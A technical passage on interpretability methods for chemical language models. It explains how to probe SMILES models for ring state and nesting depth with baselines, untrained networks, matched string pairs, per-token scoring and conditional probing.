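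With several bracket types, counting can be a shortcut, because the order of the open brackets determines which closing bracket is legal next. Counts still help predict the type, however. Jiang tested closing brackets that expose an open bracket from at least eight tokens earlier, predicting which of two types the exposed bracket was. The current token gave 49.6% accuracy and the position 49.9%, both about chance, while prefix counts gave 75.5%. This is probably because the counts show how many brackets of each type are open, and when all of them are of one type, order doesn't matter. With only the token and position baselines for comparison, a probe score of 75% would have looked like evidence that the model remembers order.

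Ring bonds are the more favourable case because a linear probe can't compute the answer from raw counts. If the probe succeeds where the token and its neighbours don't help, the network must have computed some nonlinear step. Probing the untrained network then shows whether that step needed training.

### The embedding layer and the untrained network

The baselines so far need no network. Two more come from the model under study, and both use the same kind of probe, which makes the comparison fairer.

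A probe on the embedding layer, which holds the tokens' starting vectors, is effectively a token lookup. Some models also add a position vector at this layer, which lets the probe add a position score to the token score. Unlike a table of token-position pairs, though, the probe can't learn that a late position means "open" for one token and "not open" for another. MolFormer uses position only in the attention step, so a probe on its embedding layer is a pure token lookup. One advantage over a table is that a trained embedding may place a rare token near a common one with a similar role, such as `[nH]` near `n`, which gives the probe a sensible answer for a token it hardly saw.

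An untrained network has the same architecture and tokenizer as the trained model, but random weights. The researcher probes it layer by layer in the same way, preferably with several sets of random weights, because a single set may score unusually well by chance. This baseline is useful because the network mixes token, position, neighbours and counts in ways the researcher may not have thought to list. Sparse autoencoders need the same comparison. Shuffled labels, another common control, measure how much the probe can memorise rather than how much it can recover from the input.

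The information available without training depends on the direction in which the model reads. In a left-to-right model, uniform attention yields the counts up to the current token. In a model that reads both ways, it averages the whole string, so every position receives the same totals. Those totals don't indicate the depth at a given position, since a complete string has as many closers as openers. They are very informative about the molecule as a whole, because a string with ring-closure digits nearly always contains a ring. As expected, untrained models of this kind do well at detecting rings in whole molecules.

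### Rings in networks with random weights

Karnysheva and colleagues ran the most relevant comparison for SMILES models. They started from PCQM4Mv2, a public set of about 3.7 million molecules, and drew three samples, each with 100,000 molecules for training the probes and 20,000 for testing. Standard chemistry software labelled each molecule with the substructures it contains. The researchers dropped any substructure with fewer than 200 examples, which left 78 of the 101. These were 12 kinds of ring and 66 others, such as acids, amides and halogens. All strings were canonical.

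The eight pre-trained models were MolFormer, six versions of ChemBERTa and a larger model, roberta-zinc-480m. All eight read in both directions and were trained to fill in masked symbols. They had six untrained counterparts because three of the ChemBERTa models share one architecture. For each layer and substructure, Karnysheva and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the activation of a special marker at the start of the string, which serves as a summary of the molecule. They trained each probe on equal numbers of molecules with and without the substructure.

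They scored the probes with macro F1, the plain average of the F1 for "present" and the F1 for "absent". The F1 for each answer combines how often the probe is right when it gives that answer with what share of the true cases it finds. Macro F1 was a sensible choice given the class shares in the paper's appendix. The last two columns below follow from those shares.

| Substructure | Share of test molecules | Accuracy of a constant answer | Macro F1 of a constant answer |
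|---|---|---|---|
| Any ring | 86% | 86% | 0.46 |
| Aromatic ring | 65% | 65% | 0.39 |
| Aliphatic ring | 43% | 57% | 0.36 |
| Saturated ring | 27% | 73% | 0.42 |
| Carboxylic acid | 9% | 91% | 0.48 |

With plain accuracy, a constant "no" would look like an excellent detector of carboxylic acids.

Karnysheva and colleagues plot the ring scores as curves without listing values. Both the trained and untrained models did far better on rings than on the other substructures. In the untrained models, the high scores began at the first layer. They could not have begun earlier, because the marker's starting vector is identical for every molecule and a probe on the embedding layer could only give a constant answer. After one layer, any information about the molecule in the marker's vector has come through one attention step and one feed-forward step, both with random weights. An attention step with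 random weights would produce roughly an average over the tokens.

They tentatively offered lowercase letters as an explanation only for aromatic rings, but their conclusion describes ring structures in general as surface-level properties of the input. Token counts would be such a property, and they fit the other results too. Pre-training helped most with substructures that depend on how tokens are arranged. For example, propanoic acid, `CCC(=O)O`, and methyl acetate, `CC(=O)OC`, contain the same tokens in the same numbers, but only the first is a carboxylic acid. Every pre-trained model did substantially better on carboxylic acids than its untrained counterpart.

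Saturated rings, whose bonds are all single, show the same pattern within the ring group. `C=CC1CCCCC1` and `CCC1C=CCCC1` have identical symbol counts, but the double bond is outside the ring in the first and inside it in the second, so only the first has a saturated ring. Pre-training improved the scores for saturated rings in every model except ChemBERTa-3, but brought no such gain for aromatic and aliphatic rings.

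Some scores fell after training, and the visible symbols may again be part of the explanation. Furan and thiophene are aromatic rings containing an oxygen and a sulfur atom respectively, which SMILES writes as lowercase `o` and `s`. All the trained models were worse at detecting these rings than the untrained ones. Karnysheva and colleagues suspected too little training on such molecules, and scores rose when they trained three of the models further on strings that contained them. This explanation and the one based on visible symbols could both be right. A random network passes on which letters are present because it hasn't been trained to drop them, while a trained one may use the space for other information unless its training data favor keeping the letters.

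The three ChemBERTa-2 models allow a test of halogen detection without the visible symbol, because a fault in their tokenizer turns `Cl` into `C` and `Br` into `B`. Further training on 50,000 molecules with halogens raised all three models' scores towards the same limit, which was the level of their untrained counterpart and well below the other models' scores. Karnysheva and colleagues name the tokenizer as a possible cause. If they are right, the other models' high halogen scores depended largely on seeing the symbol.

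The probing comparison lacks an obvious baseline, a linear classifier on token counts. It includes a majority label and the untrained networks, but neither shows how much of the ring score requires a network.

These results also do not measure ring state, which has a label at every token, because each molecule here has only one label per substructure. A network could detect rings in whole molecules perfectly and still hold no information about where in the string a ring bond is open. The comparison with untrained models does carry over to ring state. Without it, the high ring scores would have looked like the study's best evidence that pre-training teaches chemistry.

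The effect also appears in models that receive a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds instead of a string. *Probing Graph Representations*, a 2023 study by Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski that Karnysheva and colleagues cite, covered ten substructures and found that networks with random weights already encoded them well. Graphs have no ring-closure digits or letter case, but they often label each atom with chemical details such as whether it is aromatic, and even a random network passes information between bonded atoms. An untrained baseline is therefore just as necessary when the input lacks the visible symbols of SMILES.

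### Bracket depth in Python code

In natural data, one label may far outnumber the others, a problem that generated bracket strings can avoid. Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained language models to predict bracket depth in Python functions. Pythia-160M is a transformer, while Mamba-130M carries a running state along the text instead of using attention. A scan computed the label by adding one at each opening round, square or curly bracket and subtracting one at each closing bracket. It also counted brackets inside comments and quoted text, where they don't nest, so Jiang calls the task bracket counting.

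Linear probes at the input layer, which has done almost no processing, predicted depth with 85.9% accuracy in Pythia-160M and 81.6% in Mamba-130M, averaged over four fine-tuning runs. Jiang attributes these high scores to the labels, since most Python code sits at shallow depth. In 2,000 chunks of code, only 7 of the 16 possible label values occurred. Accuracy and balanced accuracy on this task differed by as much as 55 percentage points. Jiang concludes that the data can't support any claim about how readable depth is in absolute terms, and compares only how early each model gets close to its own best score. Pythia does so 55% of the way through its layers, and Mamba 83%.

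The skew is a convincing explanation, but Jiang doesn't report the share of tokens at the most common depth alongside the two accuracies. If 80% of tokens were at one depth, Mamba's probe would have beaten a constant answer by less than two points. If the share were 50%, the current token would have to account for much of the remaining accuracy. That is quite possible in Python, where `def` is nearly always at depth zero, and so is the `):` that ends a function's first line.

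The term "input layer" is also ambiguous, because elsewhere Jiang uses it for the activations after the network's first block. If the probes used the bare embeddings, their only information was the token itself, and a lookup table could match them. The output of the first block could already contain information from earlier tokens, including brackets. Testing a majority-label baseline and a token lookup on the same Python functions would show how much of the 85.9% and 81.6% these baselines leave unexplained.

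## Building contrasting strings

A baseline measures how much of a probe's score a surface cue could explain. Researchers need different strings to test whether the model still represents the right answer when that cue is useless. A matched pair is two strings that share chosen cues at some position but have different labels there. A predictor that uses only those cues must give both strings the same answer, so it is right about exactly one of them and its accuracy is 50%. A probe that does better must be using other information.

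### Nesting depth

The strings `CC(C(C)C)C` and `CC(C)C(C)C` both describe 2,3-dimethylbutane, a chain of four carbons with one more carbon on each of the middle two.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First string | C | C | ( | C | ( | C | ) | C | ) | C |
| Depth after | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second string | C | C | ( | C | ) | C | ( | C | ) | C |
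| Depth after | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Token 6 is `C` in both strings, at depth 2 in the first and depth 0 in the second. The token, its position, the string length and the molecule are the same, so a probe cannot use them to distinguish the two depths. It can still use the preceding token, which is `(` in the first string and `)` in the second, because a carbon right after an opening parenthesis is never at depth 0.

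Longer chains fix this by making the current token and the two before it match. In `CC(C(CCC)C)C` and `CC(C)CCC(C)C`, token 8 is the third `C` in a row, at depth 2 in the first string and depth 0 in the second. The strings describe different molecules, 2,3-dimethylhexane and 2,5-dimethylhexane, but contain the same twelve tokens in a different order.

A model that reads in both directions can still use the next token, which is `)` in the first string and `(` in the second. Adding two carbons to each string gives `CC(C(CCCCC)C)C` and `CC(C)CCCCC(C)C`, which have two `C`s on each side of token 8. If the molecule has to stay the same as well, the second of these can be paired with `CC(CCCCC(C)C)C`, another SMILES string for the same molecule. Its token 8 is also a `C` after two `C`s, but at depth 1 instead of 0.

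None of these pairs matches the numbers of opening and closing parentheses so far. At token 8 of the dimethylhexanes, the first string has two opening parentheses and no closing one, and the second has one of each. No pair that differs in depth can match both counts, because depth is the difference between them. Counting is also easy for a transformer. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) describes C-RASP, a small programming language that moves information between positions only by counting. Every C-RASP program can be translated into a transformer. Matched pairs for depth therefore test whether the model uses more than the token and its surroundings, but not whether it does more than count.

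Token counts can still be matched over the whole string, which matters for models that average over the molecule. Sieben and Zimmermann made 1,000 pairs of molecules for each of ten kinds of edit, such as swapping one atom, and trained a classifier on the model's embeddings to tell the original from the edited version. Trained models could detect most edits, but no better than an untrained network. The untrained network failed when both molecules had the same tokens, such as when two groups sit opposite each other on a benzene ring in one molecule and one position closer in the other. The two xylenes `Cc1ccc(C)cc1` and `Cc1cccc(C)c1` differ in this way. An edit that changes the token counts therefore mostly tests whether the network carries those counts into its embedding.

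### Open ring bonds

The SMILES strings `C1CCC1CCC` and `CCC1CCC1C` each contain a ring of four carbons and have the same nine tokens in a different order. Token 7 is `C` in both, but the ring bond has closed by then in the first string and is still open in the second.

Testing this position alone leaves a shortcut. The first string has had two `1`s and the second only one, so a predictor could answer "open" whenever it has counted fewer than two. Testing token 3 as well rules this out, because both strings also have a `C` there, but the bond is open only in the first string, which has had one `1`, while the second has had none. The counts 0, 1 and 2 now all occur, and the bond is open only at 1, so no cut-off on the count works.

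Combining cues linearly doesn't help either.

| Position | `C` so far | `1` so far | Position number | Previous token is `1` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First string, token 3 (open) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Second string, token 7 (open) | 6 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Total for open | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| First string, token 7 (not open) | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Second string, token 3 (not open) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total for not open | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |

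The totals agree in every column, so no weighted sum with a cut-off can separate the open positions from the others, as was the case with ethylcyclopentane. The best cut-off classifies three of the four positions correctly. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a yes-or-no probe, gives a probability of one half at all four.

However, the proof above doesn't cover counts divided by position, which an untrained network with uniform attention supplies. The share of `1`s is 1/3 and 1/7 at the positions where the bond is open, and 2/7 and 0 at the others. Multiplying the share by 84, subtracting 6, and subtracting another 20 if the previous token is `1` gives 2 and 6 where the bond is open, and −2 and −6 where it isn't. The share and the previous token together therefore classify the whole set correctly, though each is useless alone.

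The same molecule, pentylcyclohexane (a six-carbon ring with a five-carbon tail), can be written starting at the ring, as `C1CCCCC1CCCCC`, or at the tail, as `CCCCCC1CCCCC1`. Tokens 5 and 11 are `C` in both strings, as are the two tokens before each and the one after. The ring bond is open at token 5 only in the first string, and at token 11 only in the second. At token 5, the string with the open ring bond has the higher share of `1`s among the tokens so far (1/5 against 0), but at token 11 it has the lower share (1/11 against 2/11). A predictor that uses a weighted sum of this share and the position therefore can't get all four cases right, and the previous token doesn't help because it is always `C`.

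### Changing the symbols and keeping the label

The opposite kind of pair changes the visible symbols but keeps the label the same. `C1CC1CC1CC1` and `C1CC1CC2CC2` both describe two three-carbon rings joined by a carbon. At each of the eleven positions, a ring bond is open in one string only if one is also open in the other, so a probe for whether any ring bond is open should give the same outputs on both strings.

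Digit reuse is a harder test than it looks because the expression $\max(0,n) - 2\max(0,n-1)$, which turns a digit's count $n$ into ring state, works only up to a count of 2. In the first string, $n$ is 3 at tokens 8 to 10, where the second ring is open, so the expression equals −1 and wrongly indicates "not open". In the second string, each digit occurs only twice and the expression works throughout. A probe that succeeds on the second string but fails at those three tokens of the first probably relies on something like this expression. The pair would have to be scored differently for the label "which digits are open", because the correct answer changes from 1 to 2 between the strings.

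The two spellings of benzene, `c1ccccc1` and `C1=CC=CC=C1`, do the same for letter case. The second, called the Kekulé form, writes out the alternating double bonds. It removes the lowercase letters but adds three `=` tokens, which moves the fourth carbon from position 5 to position 7, so the researcher has to compare the strings atom by atom. The `=` is also a new cue. In a collection where most double bonds are in aromatic rings, the rule "`=` means a ring bond is open" could replace the old lowercase rule. Such a collection also needs strings with double bonds outside rings, such as acetic acid, to break the new rule. Cyclohexane avoids both problems because `C1CCCCC1` lines up with `c1ccccc1` token for token, but it is a different molecule.

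### Making matched sets from real molecules

Ordinary drug molecules already contain useful contrasts. Karnysheva and colleagues use the diabetes drug glibenclamide to illustrate letter case:

`COc1ccc(Cl)cc1C(=O)NCCc2ccc(S(=O)(=O)NC(=O)NC3CCCCC3)cc2`

The group `C(=O)N` occurs twice. No ring bond is open the first time, but ring bond 2 is open the second time because the whole side branch comes before that bond's closing digit. The current token, the five before it and the one after it are the same both times. The match isn't strict, because position and depth differ, but it didn't require inventing an odd molecule.

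A program can produce stricter matches in large numbers. It writes each molecule as several randomized SMILES, which moves the same atoms to different positions and depths. It writes aromatic rings in the Kekulé form and gives each ring bond a random digit that is free at that point, so digits are sometimes reused. A parser then reads every string back to confirm that it still describes the same molecule. Heidenreich did this check by rewriting molecules with OpenBabel, a chemistry toolkit, and reading them back with another, RDKit. The parser also labels each token. The program then groups positions with the same cues and keeps an equal number of each label from every group.

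```
split the molecules into a training part and a test part
for each part:
    for each molecule, k times:
        s = SMILES with random atom order and explicit double bonds
        s = s with a random free digit for each ring bond
        if s does not parse back to the same molecule: skip it
        for each token i of s:
            label = is any ring bond open after token i?
            key   = (token i, position i, tokens i-2 and i-1)
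            store (s, i) under key and label
    for each key that has both labels:
        n = number of positions with the rarer label
        keep n random positions with each label
run every baseline on the kept positions
```

For models that read in both directions, the key should also include the next two tokens and the string's length. For nesting depth, it is simplest to balance two depths at a time, such as 0 and 2.

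The split into training and test parts has to come before the matching, which is then done within each part. Suppose instead that a matched group contains one open and one closed position, and a later split puts the open one in the training part and the closed one in the test part. A lookup table learns "open" for this group and gets its only test position wrong. If this happens in most groups, the table's accuracy falls far below 50%, and so does the accuracy of a probe that has memorised its training strings.

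The last line of the program is there because the matching may contain mistakes. Only some baselines now have to be at chance.

| Baseline | Any ring bond open | Depth 0 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 50% | 50% |
| Current token, position, or two preceding tokens | 50% | 50% |
| Linear predictor on prefix counts | probably near 50%, has to be measured | 100% |
| Untrained network | has to be measured | probably high |

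With 10,000 independent test positions, a 50% baseline should score between about 49% and 51%. Positions from the same string aren't independent, so the real margin is wider. A token lookup score of 56% would still mean something is wrong. Perhaps an activation is shifted by one position, or duplicate strings remain on one side only.

### What matching costs

Matching can discard most of the data. The SMILES strings for benzimidazole, acetic acid and cyclohexane contain 28 tokens in total. Matching on the current token alone keeps 12 of them (six `C`s, two `c`s and all four `1`s). Matching on both token and position keeps none, because no token occurs at the same position with both labels. Matching keeps a larger share of a large collection with many spellings per molecule, but some positions, such as the first, can never have a match.

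Strict matching on neighbours leaves an unrepresentative sample of positions. It favours plain carbon chains, which are uniform enough to occur in any context, and the middle of the string over the ends. A probe's accuracy may therefore be higher or lower outside the matched set. Reporting the share of positions kept, along with the sizes of the molecules before and after matching, lets readers judge how widely the result applies.

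The model may also have trouble with the rewritten strings for reasons unrelated to rings or branches, as MolFormer does with non-canonical ones. If a probe's accuracy drops from 95% on canonical strings to 70% on a matched set, the missing cue and the unfamiliar spelling are both possible causes. An unmatched set, with strings rewritten in the same way but positions chosen at random, distinguishes between them. If accuracy there is also about 70%, the unfamiliar spelling caused the drop. If it stays near 95%, the probe relied on the cues that matching removed.

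Models trained on many spellings should suffer less from this. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), the chemical model MIST was fine-tuned on one spelling per molecule, and its predictions varied across spellings of the same hydrocarbon. Training on randomized strings consistently reduced the variation without harming performance. Sieben and Zimmermann saw no meaningful benefit, but they compared whole embeddings, which can differ a lot even where the final predictions agree.

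Some tokenizers merge several characters into one token. If `CCC` is a single token, two strings that line up character by character may not line up in the tokens the model receives, and "token 8" may refer to different atoms. The program therefore has to match strings on the output of the model's own tokenizer. Heidenreich measured what fraction of a string's tokens changes when the same molecule is rewritten. The change was smallest for OpenBabel's spelling and largest when every hydrogen was written out. Changing the ring digits left the number of tokens the same.

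### Invalid strings as negative examples

Researchers can also test for structure by checking whether a model distinguishes valid strings from broken ones. This needs negative examples, and carelessly chosen ones are easy to detect without understanding the structure. Among randomly generated invalid strings of 20 round brackets, about 84% have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A rule that only compares these two totals rejects those strings and accepts every valid one, so it is right about 92% of the time on an even mixture of valid and invalid strings.

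Equal totals remove that rule. `(()())` is valid and `())(()` isn't, although both have three brackets of each kind and the same first and last token. With two bracket types, `([])` and `([)]` even have the same depth at every position. But `[` directly followed by `)` never occurs in a valid string, so a model could reject the second one from those two tokens alone. Adding an inner pair of brackets removes this cue. In `([()])` and `([())]`, depth again matches at every position, and every two neighbouring tokens could occur in a valid string. Detecting the error in the second string requires knowing the order in which the brackets opened.

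SMILES strings are harder to make invalid without also changing their visible symbols. Cutting off the end shortens the string, and deleting a ring digit changes the number of digits. Kenneth and colleagues gave MolFormer several kinds of corrupted SMILES and found that most affected few latents strongly. Strings in which an atom had too many bonds were the exception. These corruptions introduced new bond tokens, and latents for those tokens responded. A probe could separate such strings from valid ones using an extra `=` alone, even if the model did not encode how many bonds carbon can form.

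A damaged string may also still be valid. Exchanging the middle two digits of `C1CC1CC2CC2` gives `C1CC2CC1CC2`, which is a valid molecule with two rings that share atoms, even though the crossed ring bonds make it look wrong. Every negative example therefore has to go through the parser as well, to confirm that it is invalid. Matched pairs of valid strings avoid most of these difficulties, and there is little reason to use anything else when probing for ring state and depth.

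### AMORE and later tests of rewritten strings

In *Lost in Translation* (2024), Ganeeva, Sakhovskiy and colleagues used rewritten strings to test eleven language models without training a probe. Their test, AMORE, takes strings for a set of molecules and rewrites each one so that it still describes the same molecule. The model turns every original and rewritten string into an embedding, averaged over the string's tokens. For each original, the test finds the rewritten string with the nearest embedding and counts a success if both describe the same molecule. A model whose embeddings reflected only the molecule would always succeed.

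They used 3,300 molecules from ChEBI-20, a collection of molecules with text descriptions, and 918 isomers, which share the formula C9H12N2O but differ in structure. A follow-up, *Measuring Chemical LLM robustness to molecular representations* (Ganeeva, Khrabrov and colleagues, 2025), added a twelfth model and random atom order. The ranges below run from the worst language model to the best. Edit distance is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace, divided by the length of the original ChEBI-20 string.

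| Rewrite | Edit distance | Success, ChEBI-20 | Success, isomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ring digits | 0.04 | 62–98% | 37–93% |
| Kekulé form | 0.46 | 33–77% | 25–45% |
| Canonical form | 0.53 | 23–63% | 22–39% |
| Random atom order | 0.65 | 7–51% | 7–19% |
| All hydrogens written out | 2.23 | 1–6% | 0–2% |

Ganeeva and colleagues conclude that the models overfit to one way of writing molecules. The low scores support this, at least for embeddings averaged over the string. The high scores are much harder to interpret. The rows are also in order of edit distance, as one would expect if the embeddings mostly reflected which tokens the string contains. New ring digits change about one token in 25, so an average over all tokens changes little.

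The best language model on new ring digits was SciFive, with 98% on ChEBI-20 and 93% on the isomers. SciFive was trained on general and biomedical text but not on SMILES. BARTSmiles, which was trained on 1.7 billion SMILES strings, came last on ChEBI-20 with 62%. This row therefore doesn't measure knowledge of rings. An untrained network and a simple search for the string with the smallest edit distance would have been informative additions.

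The rewrites also change more than their names suggest. One published example is the antidepressant duloxetine hydrochloride. The ChEBI-20 string already has uppercase letters and explicit double bonds:

`CNCCC(C1=CC=CS1)OC2=CC=CC3=CC=CC=C32.Cl`

The "Kekulé" version moves the branches but doesn't change the letter case, so the score for that row doesn't measure the effect of letter case. The version with new ring digits is a cleaner contrast because it only replaces 1 with 4 and 3 with 7.

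New digits did change the models' output, though usually not by much. On a task that asks whether a molecule blocks BACE, an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease, accuracy fell from 82% to 78% for ZINC-RoBERTa and rose from 77% to 78% for ChemBERTa. The test set had about 150 molecules, so the larger change amounts to six molecules. In a more striking case, Text+Chem T5, a model that writes descriptions of molecules, was given duloxetine hydrochloride with new digits and described a salt of irinotecan, an unrelated cancer drug. Its description of the original string was also wrong, but in a different way.

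Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026) varied the spelling more systematically in *MolecularIQ*. Their benchmark has 5,111 questions about 849 molecules, such as how many rings a molecule has, and software can check every answer. For each molecule, they chose randomly between canonical and random atom order, and independently between lowercase and Kekulé form, so the effect of each choice can be estimated separately. The language models they tested lost accuracy on both kinds of rewrite, and a smaller group also did worse with new ring digits. Because the benchmark tests models' answers, it doesn't show whether the activations still held the ring structure when the answer was wrong. A probe on matched positions tests this directly.

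### DeepSMILES and SELFIES

Changing the notation might seem a simpler way to remove telltale symbols. DeepSMILES and SELFIES, two alternatives to SMILES, were designed to help generative models write fewer invalid molecules. *Molecular String Representation Preferences in Pretrained LLMs* (Baker, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) gives dichloromethane, a carbon with two chlorines, in all three notations.

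| Notation | Dichloromethane | Benzene |
|---|---|---|
| SMILES | `C(Cl)Cl` | `c1ccccc1` |
| DeepSMILES | `CCl)Cl` | `cccccc6` |
| SELFIES | `[C][Branch1][C][Cl][Cl]` | `[C][=C][C][=C][C][=C][Ring1][=Branch1]` |

DeepSMILES drops the opening parenthesis of a branch and writes one closing parenthesis for each atom in the branch. It also replaces the two ring digits with one number, the ring's size, at the end of the ring. Nothing marks the start of a ring or branch, so the question "is a ring bond open?" has no direct equivalent. The dimethylhexane `CC(C(CCC)C)C` becomes `CCCCCC)))C))C`, and a model can't determine from the first six `C`s alone that four of them belong to branches.

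SELFIES puts a marker before a branch and after the atoms of a ring, and the token that follows the marker encodes a number. In dichloromethane the second `[C]` gives the length of the branch rather than a carbon atom, and in benzene the final `[=Branch1]` gives how far back the ring bond goes. Token identity is therefore a less reliable way to find carbons in SELFIES than in SMILES. SELFIES also has no lowercase aromatic atoms. Atom order can still vary, since ethanol can be `[C][C][O]` or `[O][C][C]`, although Baker and colleagues call SELFIES a canonical notation.

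Both notations still mark rings with visible symbols. A `6` in DeepSMILES or a `[Ring1]` in SELFIES shows that the molecule contains a ring as plainly as a pair of `1`s does in SMILES, and the `6` also shows the ring's size. DeepSMILES keeps the lowercase letters. An untrained network would pass all of these symbols on to the probe, so probes for rings in whole molecules would still need the same baselines.

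A model trained on SMILES can't simply switch to another notation. Baker and colleagues asked four general language models to predict five molecular properties. Without worked examples, neither DeepSMILES nor SELFIES gave any model its best score on any task, which they attribute to these notations being rare in the training data. With five examples in the prompt, these notations often matched or beat SMILES. A drop in accuracy after a change of notation could therefore come from unfamiliarity alone.

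The notations are more useful when the researcher trains the same architecture separately on each. Ring membership and other labels that describe the molecule can be defined in all three, but different symbols indicate them in each notation. If a ring-membership probe performs better on the trained model than on an untrained one by a similar margin in every notation, a cue specific to SMILES is a less likely explanation for the improvement. This comparison requires several training runs, whereas the matched pairs above can be used on an existing model.

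## Fitting and scoring a probe with the token held fixed

Matching strings removes a cue from the data but discards many positions. Researchers can also keep ordinary strings and hold the token fixed while fitting and scoring the probe. This takes much less work, since most of the methods below need only the activations that an ordinary probe already uses.

### Scoring each token separately

Suppose a probe for "any ring bond open" has learned only which answer is more common for each token. The numbers below are invented.

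| Token | Positions | Open | Not open | Probe's answer | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `c` | 5,000 | 4,900 | 100 | open | 98% | 50% |
| `C` | 3,000 | 120 | 2,880 | not open | 96% | 50% |
| `O` | 1,600 | 80 | 1,520 | not open | 95% | 50% |
| `1` | 400 | 200 | 200 | open | 50% | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 5,300 | 4,700 | | 95% | 95% |

The probe is right at 95% of positions, and its balanced accuracy over all positions is also 95%. Neither figure shows that the probe gives the same answer for every occurrence of a token, which makes its balanced accuracy within each token only 50%. Plain accuracy within each token can also hide this problem. The probe scores 98% on `c` by always answering that a ring bond is open, because that is true of 98% of `c`s.

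Scoring a real probe this way means computing its balanced accuracy separately for each token, such as `C` or `1`, and averaging the results. An equal average gives a token with 60 positions as much influence as one with 6,000, while an average weighted by number of positions mostly reflects accuracy on carbon. Either is defensible, but it is better to list the scores for common tokens as well. This method excludes tokens that always have the same label, so readers also need to know what share of positions remains.

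A probe fitted on all tokens at once has a single cut-off, which can hide information in its scores. Suppose its score is 4 at every `c` where a ring bond is open and 3 at every other `c`, and the cut-off is 0. It labels every `c` open, so its balanced accuracy there is 50%, even though the scores separate the two cases perfectly. AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. For `c`, it is the probability that a random position with an open ring bond gets a higher score than a random position without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The token's starting vector adds the same amount to the score at every `c`, so it doesn't affect the AUC.

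Position and neighbouring tokens can still predict the label among occurrences of the same token. Baselines that use them therefore need the same within-token scoring, and the probe has to beat their scores, not just 0.5.

Jiang's test of which bracket type is innermost after a closing bracket is a strict version of this, because a baseline using only the current token scores about 50%. Matching the prefix counts and the last four tokens brought the baselines that use those cues to exactly 50%. In transformers trained to predict this bracket type, the probe reached 96% after the third of four layers. It reached 54% in transformers trained on the same strings to predict only nesting depth. With the easy cues removed, the score depended strongly on what the network had learned.

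### Subtracting each token's mean

The second method changes how the researcher fits the probe. Let $v(i)$ be the token at position $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if a ring bond is open and 0 if not. From each activation and each label, subtract the average for that token, then fit a linear regression to what is left:

$$\tilde h_i = h_i - \bar h_{v(i)}, \qquad \tilde y_i = y_i - \bar y_{v(i)}, \qquad \tilde y_i \approx w \cdot \tilde h_i$$

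Both averages are computed from the training strings only. In the earlier set of benzimidazole, acetic acid and cyclohexane, five of the eight `C`s have an open ring bond, so the label at a `C` becomes 0.375 if one is open and −0.625 if not. Both `2`s have an open ring bond, so their labels become 0 and recognising a `2` does not help the probe.

The weights $w$ have an exact interpretation. Consider a regression that receives the activation and may also choose a separate constant $a_v$ for each token:

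$$y_i \approx a_{v(i)} + w \cdot h_i$$

For any given $w$, the best constant is $a_v = \bar y_v - w \cdot \bar h_v$. Substituting it into the equation gives $\tilde y_i \approx w \cdot \tilde h_i$, so the two regressions have the same best $w$. This is a case of the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem for least-squares regression. The constants already fit each token's average label perfectly, so $w$ can only improve the fit by explaining differences between positions with the same token, which is the activation's linear contribution beyond token identity. The result also holds with the usual penalty on large weights, if the penalty doesn't apply to the constants. It doesn't hold for logistic regression, where the researcher has to include the token constants in the fit.

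Subtracting each token's mean removes only what is constant for that token. For example, Kenneth and colleagues describe a MolFormer latent that responds to `C` more strongly towards the end of the string. After subtraction, its value at a `C` is negative early in the string and positive late, so it still indicates position, though only at carbons. Such interactions between the token and another cue can help the probe even if the model does not track rings.

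The method can also remove real signal. In the invented table, 84% of the label's variance lies between tokens, because ring bonds are mostly open at `c` and mostly not at `C` and `O`. Even if a network tracked ring state perfectly, the subtraction would attribute that 84% to the tokens and leave only 16% for the probe to explain. A probe that explains most of that 16% is still good evidence of something beyond the token.

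Researchers can remove other cues in the same way, by regressing both the activations and the labels on them and keeping the residuals. With prefix counts, this fails for nesting depth because the counts determine depth exactly, so the residual the probe would predict is zero everywhere. Ring state keeps a residual because it depends on whether a count is odd or even.

### Conditional probing

Researchers often report a probe's score minus a baseline's score. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, show that this can make an informative activation look useless. In the table above, the token lookup is wrong at 500 positions. Suppose an activation contains only a correction, which is +1 where the lookup wrongly predicts "not open", −1 where it wrongly predicts "open", and 0 elsewhere. A probe on this activation alone gets 56% right, 39 points below the lookup, but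 adding the correction to the lookup's prediction gives the right label at every position.

Their solution is to give the baseline to both probes. If $B$ is the baseline and $\phi(X)$ the activation, the score is

$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B;0])$$

where Perf is the performance of a probe on the joined inputs and 0 is a placeholder of the same size as the activation. For the imagined activation this gives 100% − 95%, or 5 points. The activation earns credit for what it adds and loses nothing for what it lacks. If $B$ marks only the current token and the probe is a least-squares regression, the activation gets the same weights as in the mean-subtraction method. Conditional probing extends the idea to logistic regression and to any set of cues.

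Hewitt and colleagues measure performance in bits. For each position, take $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, and average. If $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average that any probe in a chosen family $\mathcal V$ can reach, the score estimates

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, \phi(X))$$

They call this usable information because it depends on what the probes in the family can do. An encrypted message determines its topic as fully as the plain text does, but a linear probe could hardly recover the topic from the encrypted version.

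In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments on English, the baseline was the network's input vector for each word. ELMo, an older language model, has two layers above its word vectors. For predicting parts of speech, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits in the first layer and 0.16 in the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss in the second layer was therefore information already available from the word alone. They found the same pattern in RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer, where information not available from the word alone remained usable much deeper into the network. Predictions of names and sentiment showed no such change.

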